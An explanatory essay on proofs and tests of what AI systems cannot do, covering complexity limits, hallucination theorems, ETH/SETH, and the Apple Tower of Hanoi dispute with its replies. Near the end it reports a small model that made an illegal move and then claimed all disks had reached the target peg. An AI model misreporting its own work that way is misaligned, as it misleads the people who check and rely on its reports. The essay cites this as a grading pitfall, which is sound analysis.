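TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting. It probably doesn't include following five cups through a shuffle of any length and giving their final order. This depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believed the conjecture when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, but nobody had proved it. The limit also applies only when the shuffle can be of any length. A large enough transformer could give the final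 order in one pass for shuffles of up to, say, fifty swaps.

A person watching the cups would keep track of the order after each swap, and a transformer can do the same if it is allowed to write the order down. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve every problem that, like the cups, needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a model with a small change to its design can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length.

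So the same network is subject to a strict limit when it must answer at once and a much looser one when it can write out intermediate steps first. These results are about which weights exist, and training may not find them. They also don't establish how much writing a particular product needs for a particular job. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) gives bounds on the written steps needed for multiplication in simplified models, and cautions that the bounds "do not quantify the reasoning requirements of deployed systems".

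### Two theorems about hallucination

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no model can avoid it entirely. Their proof uses a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. They number all the models in some class as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and number all the questions too. They then define a "truth" in which the right answer to question i differs from the answers that the first i models give. Model M₇ is therefore wrong on question 7 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

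The proof is valid, but it applies to any computer program that answers questions, and to people too if a computer could do what brains do. The true answers in the proof are chosen only to make each model on the list wrong at least once, so the theorem implies nothing about how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask. Xu and colleagues also count any answer other than the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

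Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang allowed for the answer "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They first studied base models, which have had only pretraining, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a well-calibrated base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning resembles Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method for estimating how many species a naturalist has missed. If many species have been seen only once, that suggests many more have not been seen at all.

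Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A program could answer questions from a stored list, do arithmetic with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be very useful. They blame part of the problem on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so that even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer.

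"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence level t in the question and scoring a right answer as 1 point, abstaining as 0, and a wrong answer as −t/(1 − t). If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of −4 and the model does better to abstain.

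The two papers are compatible. Xu and colleagues proved that no program can answer every question correctly in every possible world. Kalai and colleagues were concerned with false statements, which a system can avoid by declining to answer. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with medical questions needs to know how often it is wrong and how often it declines to answer, and Xu's theorem gives neither figure.

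### An argument that learning cannot produce a human-like mind

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that training on examples of human behaviour cannot produce human-like AI. They argued that the computation required is intractable, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

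Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, but it must run in a tractable amount of time and find a program, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. They proved that if a method could always do this, it could also solve a problem that complexity theorists had already shown to be hard. The problem is to tell from samples whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does much better than chance.

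The argument has two strengths. It requires a system only to beat chance, which is a far lower bar than matching a person, and it covers learning methods that nobody has invented yet. It assumes that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists would object to this assumption, which is somewhat stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ.

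In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy raised a different objection, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The problem it shows to be hard is learning from samples that could come from almost any source, including sources that make learning as difficult as possible. Human behaviour is one particular source, so a method could fail on the hardest sources and still learn from people. To repair the proof, Guerzhoy argued, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which can make them good at learning from some sources and bad at learning from others.

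Guerzhoy is right about this. Nothing in the formal problem refers to people, so if the samples were relabelled as positions and legal moves in Othello, the same theorem would seem to show that no network can learn Othello from examples. Li and colleagues' network did learn it. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every source, and Othello is an easy source. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is also easy to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that it is hard, and the theorem leaves that question open.

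### When an assumption turns out to be false

Many proofs of limits in computer science assume that some unproved hypothesis is true. In October 2026, two of the most widely used of these hypotheses were disproved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH) are conjectures about satisfiability, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In k-SAT, no clause has more than k parts, so in 3SAT none has more than three. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with n. Under SETH, as k increases, no method can do much better than trying every setting. More precisely, for any ε above zero, there is some k for which k-SAT needs about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

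OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes both ETH and SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives its running time on k-SAT as 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), for any fixed k. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so both hypotheses are false. Belief in SETH had never been unanimous. The slides for an undated talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, include the statement "I believe SETH is false", followed by an admission that this was a minority opinion.

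One of the limits proved by assuming SETH concerns attention, the step in which a transformer works out how much each token should draw on every other. For n tokens the simple method makes n² comparisons, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that, under SETH, whether a faster method exists depends on the size of the input numbers. If they stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention in time barely more than proportional to n. If they reach a constant multiple of √(log n), then under SETH no algorithm can do it in time n raised to any fixed power below 2, such as n^1.99. Both results allow only a very small error and assume that each token's vector has a number of entries proportional to log n.

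What the second result shows without SETH depends on its proof, which links attention to SETH through two other problems. A fast algorithm for attention would give a fast algorithm for finding approximately nearest neighbours among a set of points. That would give a fast algorithm for a problem called orthogonal vectors, which would contradict SETH.

The orthogonal vectors problem is to take two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s and find one vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. Checking all pairs takes about N² steps. The blog post *puzzling evidence* (2015) describes how Ryan Williams linked this problem to satisfiability. He split the n variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. For each setting, he wrote a vector with one position per clause, with a 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and a 1 if it doesn't. If a vector from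 one half and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same position, their two settings together satisfy every clause. An algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) rules out.

A faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have refuted SETH, but the refutation of SETH doesn't supply a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which holds that nobody can do much better than checking all pairs, is still open. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, point out that Alman and Song's proof relies on orthogonal vectors, so their bound holds if that conjecture does. The lower bound for whole transformers in *On the Computational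 Hardness of Transformers* (2026) is also conditional, and needs either SETH or a version of the conjecture with several lists.

Alman and Song's bound therefore now depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which has itself lost some of its support. Until October, anyone who believed SETH had to believe this conjecture as well. The main evidence left for it is that decades of searching have produced only slight improvements on checking all pairs. The same was true of 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, until Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered its exponent from 2 to 1.9992, also in October. Chukhin proved, without relying on any hypothesis, that circuits of fixed depth with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't do much better than exhaustive search on orthogonal vectors, if the vectors are somewhat longer than in the usual conjecture.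 This gives the conjecture some support, but falls well short of proving it, because general computers are much more powerful than such circuits.

Other limits need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues returned to a 1990 hypothesis by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that is weaker than ETH and consistent with the new algorithms. One example is the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network of n points so that linked points differ. Under ETH, no algorithm could solve it in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under the 1990 hypothesis, no algorithm can solve it in 2^(n^0.99) steps. They contrasted this with a *WIRED* headline that declared decades of research "irrelevant". The new algorithms don't refute van Rooij's assumption either, because they are still far too slow to count as tractable.

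None of this sped up any real computer. A hypothesis about what happens as inputs grow without limit can be false and still describe every input anyone will ever have. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

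A true lower bound can also matter little in practice. Alman and Song's bound concerns the hardest inputs, and a trained model's inputs may be easier. They may still not be easy enough for the fast algorithm, because Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues found in *Support Basis* that real models rarely keep their numbers as small as it requires. Huang and Chen have a faster method without that requirement, for vectors with a fixed number of entries d. Its running time is almost proportional to n when d is two or three, and grows as n^(4/3) when d is four or five. The general exponent is 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. When d is 64, a common size in transformers, the exponent is about 1.94, so most of the advantage over n² is gone. A bound on the exponent also doesn't rule out speedups that leave the exponent unchanged. Engineers have made attention much faster with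 methods such as FlashAttention, which still compares every pair of tokens but uses memory more efficiently.

### Learning a system's behaviour from data

In 2026 the University of Cambridge announced a proof that some problems are beyond "even the most powerful AI", however much data it gets. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, researchers at Cambridge and the University of California, Santa Barbara, set out the mathematics in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

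They considered a system that moves from one state to the next by an unknown rule, and an algorithm that is given pairs of consecutive states. The algorithm has to find the system's spectrum, a set of numbers that describe the rhythms in its behaviour and how quickly they fade. For sea ice, one of these rhythms is the yearly cycle of freezing and melting. As the data increase, the algorithm's answers must get closer and closer to the true spectrum.

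Colbrook and colleagues proved that for certain classes of system, no algorithm can do this for every member. One class consists of continuous, reversible systems on a disk that preserve area, as an idealised frictionless system would. Even a randomised algorithm can't guarantee success across the class with a probability above 50%. The result covers every kind of computer and every way of collecting the data. The proof works by altering systems so that they still fit the data but mislead the algorithm. Part of the difficulty is that averages over time can take arbitrarily long to settle, so the algorithm can't determine when it has enough data.

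This is a strong theorem that depends on no unproved hypothesis, but the same paper also gives conditions under which learning is possible. If we know that the system preserves volume, and know a limit on how far apart one step can carry two nearby states, there is an algorithm that always converges and reports how large its error could be. Such a limit always exists for the systems the paper covers, and the difficulty comes from not knowing it. With only one of these two pieces of information, learning is still possible by increasing two quantities in order, for example by letting the amount of data grow indefinitely before increasing the number of measurements.

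Working out exactly why learning could fail helped Colbrook and colleagues to design their methods, which they tried on Arctic sea ice. For forecasts more than a month ahead, the methods predicted which areas would be open water more accurately than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million adjustable weights. They also trained in under a second on a laptop, while IceNet needs more than a day on a graphics processor.

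The university's announcement also suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make things up. The paper says only that its results may shed light on this, and it contains no theorem about chatbots. Answering a question is a different task from recovering the spectrum of an arbitrary system, and a language model can also look things up or check what it has written.

An earlier result by Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen applies more directly to neural networks. Their work, which the University of Cambridge reported in 2022, shows that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can produce it, however much data is available. It is a proved case of the gap that Minsky and Papert suspected in multilayer perceptrons between what a network could compute and what training can find. Colbrook said that the issue arises "where you need a guarantee",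 and many uses of AI don't need one.

### Questions to put to a proof

Somebody who meets a new proof that AI cannot do something can ask four questions about it.

- Does it concern the worst case or the typical case? Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve instances with huge numbers of variables, because those instances have a structure that programs can exploit.
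- Which resources does it limit, and by how much? *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new hypothesis to support limits on comparing strings of text. Under it, no algorithm can take time n^1.9, but one could still take n² divided by a power of log n.
- What does it assume, and has anyone proved the assumptions? When Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed more than forty such results, they found some too specific to apply widely and others with unstated assumptions. They marked several as unproved, including the claim that advanced AI can't be explained, and they marked the uncontrollability of AI as shown only non-rigorously and under "degenerate conditions".
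- Which extensions does it exclude? A proof about a model that answers immediately doesn't cover one that can write out its reasoning, use a calculator or decline to answer.

The "no free lunch" theorems, which people sometimes cite against the possibility of general intelligence, show why one should ask all four questions. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, David Wolpert proved that if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average. More computing power doesn't get around this result, and neither does extending an algorithm, since the result covers every algorithm. But the average is over all conceivable problems, and in nearly all of those the data are patternless noise that nobody would want to learn. The assumption that every problem is equally likely is also false in the real world, which has regularities such as the sun rising every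 morning, so some algorithms can do much better than others.

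## What a failed test shows about what a system could do

Most people who say that an AI system can't do something are relying on a test it failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failure shows only that the system didn't do the task with the prompt, tools and amount of working space it was given. One success under fair conditions is enough to show that a system can do a task.

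### How much one failure should count

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do some task. If it can't, it will always fail. If it can, it still fails 60% of the time, perhaps because the prompt is unclear or the system runs out of room. After one failure, the chance that it can do the task is:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%

Five failures are much stronger evidence if they are independent. A capable system would fail all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the chance that the system is capable drops to about 7%. But suppose the five tests share a flaw, such as a prompt that leaves out one of the rules, and there is a 60% chance that the flaw is bad enough to make a capable system fail every time. Then five failures, or even five hundred, are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance that the system is capable stays at 37.5%.

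| How often a capable system fails | After one failure | After five independent failures | After five failures with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | under 0.001% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 7.2% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 43.6% | 48.7% |

The chance that a capable system would fail a test depends on how the tester tries to draw out the ability. A tester who has tried many prompts, allowed plenty of working space and offered tools can argue that a capable system would rarely have failed, but typing the question once doesn't support that claim.

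Some claims about the limits of AI are about reliability, and a system's failure rate is direct evidence for or against them. Someone who says that a system can't be trusted with a payroll has to show only that it makes mistakes too often, not that it never gets one right.

Even a flawless test covers only the system that took it. The next system has different parameters and often a different kind of training, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the old one came to succeeding. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles and found that those released before late 2024 solved none or almost none. By March 2026 the best model solved 27%. The early scores were accurate for those models, but a claim that language models can't solve such puzzles would have been proved wrong within about 18 months. The benchmark also counts timeouts and server errors separately from wrong answers,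 so a crashed request isn't mistaken for an inability to solve the puzzle.

### Apple's puzzle study

The best-known recent dispute about a failed test began in June 2025, when six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules, and because a program could check every move.

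- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk moves at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
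- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. This began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 and 255 moves), four checkers a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

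Two findings suggested that output limits alone did not explain the result. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning instead of more, although most were well within their output limits. And when the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

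In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus argued that if a billion-dollar system can't solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, the chances of such models reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "truly remote". Under his post, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight disks, and another that a chatbot had managed nine, though only at off-peak times. Nobody checked these reports, but one verified success like these would show that the model can solve the puzzle.

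Apple's own data contained such a success. DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disk puzzle when it always chose the most probable next token, but it solved it 18.2% of the time when it picked tokens at random in the usual way. In Blocks World, with the same change, R1 collapsed at 30 blocks instead of 4.

### The replies, and Marcus's defence

The most widely shared reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections.

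The most damaging criticism concerned the River Crossing puzzle. Apple had tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, but no solution exists for more than five pairs, so the models scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Apple's revised paper drops those cases and notes that the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. In one replication, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." But an earlier version of his paper greatly overestimated the length of the answers. The corrected version estimates about ten tokens per move, so the answer for 12 disks fits within the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed, and the models were failing far below that. Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early.

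His remaining objection was that the models can work out how to solve the puzzle and fail only at writing out every move. He asked several of them for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus conceded that Apple should have dealt with the length limit, but replied that it doesn't explain failures at eight disks. He is right, because the 255 moves required, at ten tokens each, take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Apple's revised paper adds that with eight disks the first illegal move came at around move 40. A model that was only abbreviating would write correct moves and then stop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a study from October 2025,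 also supports Marcus's point. In its rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, Claude and DeepSeek models had 30,000 tokens and never ran out.

Marcus called Lawsen's reply "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The reply did contain errors, but its objection about River Crossing was correct, and Apple changed its paper.

Marcus and Apple gave the same answer about the programs: a student in a calculus exam can't complain that software could do the integral, because the teacher wants to know whether the student understands it. Marcus added that if a model needs a program to solve the puzzle, that vindicates his long-standing view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code.

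The two sides agree about much of what happened but disagree about which extensions count. Apple's evidence supports the claim that a language model of 2025 can't reliably write out 255 moves unaided, but a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing and running a program refutes the claim that language models can't solve it. Marcus's claim about AGI needs much stronger support, because AI developers are free to let their systems run programs.

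Marcus also wrote that larger models may well succeed where these failed, but that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which task. That is a good reason not to trust a model with a task nobody has tested it on. But it also counts against his own argument, because it is an equally good reason not to conclude from the failure of five models that a larger one will fail.

### Does a sudden collapse mean a failure of reasoning?

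Later tests confirmed some of Apple's findings and overturned others. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still broke down at around eight disks. But when they used only solvable cases of River Crossing, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, even with three pairs, which is the most that boat can get across and the point where the models Apple tested had collapsed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

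In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but fell steeply beyond some size, often by more than 50%. They reasoned that a system that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as the puzzle grows, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching.

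That inference is doubtful, and a formula in their own paper shows why. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting all L moves right is about p^L. Each extra disk doubles L. Here is what happens to a system that follows the algorithm perfectly except for an occasional random slip:

| Disks | Moves | One slip per 100 moves | One slip per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
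| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the column for one slip per 100 moves, performance seems to collapse at eight disks, but a careful, tired person would get the same results. A later system that slipped a tenth as often would solve eight disks most of the time, without any new kind of reasoning.

Random slips at a fixed rate don't explain all the mistakes. Apple found that Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, which suggests that longer puzzles make each move less reliable. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed rate fits the data badly. They proposed that small errors in the transformer's attention step build up as the task gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses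 a threshold.

The two adjustable numbers in their formula for accuracy are r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. If r is one in 10,000, accuracy again plateaus and then falls steeply, from 98% at length 50 to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

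Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the tasks well and failed completely on one. A good fit shows that a system with a sound method but noisy execution would be expected to collapse suddenly. It doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, because other processes could produce a similar curve. Apple's finding that the models do no better when given the algorithm is also consistent with noisy execution, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips.

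### What a better set-up can add

If slips are the problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system requested each move separately and took votes until one answer led by a set margin, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Sampling a model several times and voting on each move can make a system much more reliable than the model alone. Suppose a model picks the right move 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and every error is the same wrong move. If voting stops when one move is three votes ahead, the wrong move wins about once in a million times (1 in 1 + 99³). The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes just over a million moves, so the system has about a 34% chance of finishing it without an error. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance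 to about 99%.

This depends on the errors being independent, and sometimes they aren't. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, with the solution method in the prompt. Most moves were easy, but at a few positions the model chose the same wrong move more than half the time, which is a real example of the shared flaw in the earlier arithmetic. Voting makes the right move even less likely at those positions. If it gets 40% of the votes, it is the first to reach a three-vote lead only 23% of the time.

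To remedy this, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the previous one. They then took a vote on what those longer predictions implied for the next move. With no change to the models themselves, o4-mini went from 0% to 76% with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% with 15.

Before that change, GPT-5.2 with ordinary voting had solved the puzzle 96% of the time with 16 a side but never with 15. A tester who stopped at 15 would have reported a limit that the results at 16 disproved. Different models also had trouble at largely different positions, so the difficulty came mostly from the models rather than the puzzle.

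Tom Davidson and colleagues had already surveyed gains of this kind in December 2023. They looked at techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, and estimated how much more training computation would have produced each gain. Most of the techniques gave the same improvement as a more than fivefold increase in training computation, and some as a more than twentyfold increase, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

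A more elaborate set-up can also make a system perform worse. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair began to struggle at four disks. They made few illegal moves but often went back and forth endlessly. A tester who has tried one elaborate set-up may not have found the best one, and that set-up may work less well than a plain prompt.

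### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Further training can also improve a model's performance. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely, gives a model new abilities or only makes it use those it already had.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

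A model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training, then solve one 60% of the time and the other never after training. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model looks far better, averaging 30% against 5%. But if each model gets 128 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Trained models scored higher when k was small, but their untrained versions overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that current methods make a model better at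 finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

*ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion a month later. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The two results may be compatible, since Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether much longer training would change theirs. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports evidence on both sides.

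More recent work supports a compromise. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly, while sustained training also modestly improved its reasoning.

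*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning by teaching some to reason only forwards from the given facts, some only backwards from the goal, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning then made each strategy work on longer problems, but the forwards-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only models at about 50%. Models taught both strategies did better because they learned during training when to use each. No model invented a new strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of training problems can still take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

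Part of the disagreement is about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. One researcher could say the model had the ability before the training, and another that the training created it.

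For judging a claim about AI's limits, the 29 problems matter more than the label. The untrained model failed all of them when it gave only its most probable answer, so a tester could have reported 29 failures out of 29, even though the model could solve each of them with more attempts. The problems aren't a typical sample, because the researchers picked ones that the model solved after training. Many attempts are also useful in practice only when something can pick out the right one, as a program that runs tests on code can. A person who wants legal advice and can't judge it doesn't benefit from one correct answer among 63 wrong ones.

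### When a success misleads

A success proves an ability only if the system had no other way to succeed. The system in the earlier example has a 50% chance of being capable and, if it is, succeeds 40% of the time. If an incapable system would also get the item right 10% of the time, by luck or because the answer was in its training data, one success raises the chance that the system is capable to 80%. If an incapable system would succeed 40% of the time, a success leaves that chance at 50%.

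A common worry is that test problems have leaked into a model's training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 one. One explanation is that the 2024 problems and their answers were in the training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 2025 problems could have been harder for models without being harder for people.

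Luck matters most when a system gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the untrained model got right, at least one solution was sound. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. So the untrained models' high scores were mostly not due to luck.

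Even if a test hasn't leaked, a model may pass it from memory and seem more capable than it is. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model that writes it may be reproducing it. Marcus made this objection to Lawsen's experiment, and it is fair but limited. A better test would change the rules so that the textbook program no longer works. Shojaee and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own results, where Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing, perhaps because large river crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

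Careless marking produces false successes too. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model's attempt at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. Its moves were correct up to move 22, but move 23 was illegal. Its output ended after 63 moves with the claim that all the disks had reached the target peg. A marker who read only the last line would have passed it. In the puzzle studies, a program replays every move to prevent this error.

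Because of these errors, a good score on a public test can mislead us about what a system can do, as can a failure caused by a poor prompt. A new problem with a checkable answer protects against both leaks and careless marking, so a success on one is hard to attribute to anything other than ability.

### Demonstrated and theoretical limits

A demonstrated limit is secure because it is narrow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi with Apple's prompt in 2025, and that will stay true however well later models do. But the result covers only one model, one prompt and one token budget. It doesn't show that the same model would fail if it could write a program, let alone that its successors would.

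Theoretical limits are broader because they can apply to a model of any size, however it was trained. Lawsen discusses one that people have proposed as a fundamental limit on language models. If every token has a 99.99% chance of being right, an output of 10,000 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time, and at 99.9% the figure is under 0.005%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that nothing catches the model's mistakes. The system that solved the 20-disk puzzle used voting to catch mistakes on each move, and it completed a million moves without an error.

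The optimistic theory, that voting should make any task of this kind solvable, also assumes that errors are independent and that the right move is the most common answer. When Pushkin and Abbé tested voting on Checker Jumping, they found positions where the right move wasn't the most common answer, and voting failed there. Solving those positions required a new method.

Evidence of a limit is most convincing when theory and tests agree about where failure should occur. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer answering in a single pass provably can't follow shuffles of unlimited length. The proof predicts failures that go away when the model writes out its steps, and a tester can check both the failures and their disappearance. Apple's study had no such theory behind its "fundamental barriers." It gives good reason to be nearly certain that the models it tested would fail again under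 the same conditions. But for a model released two years later, with room to work and permission to run code, a forecaster should rely much more on the trend in results than on those failures.

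## Limits inferred from how the models work

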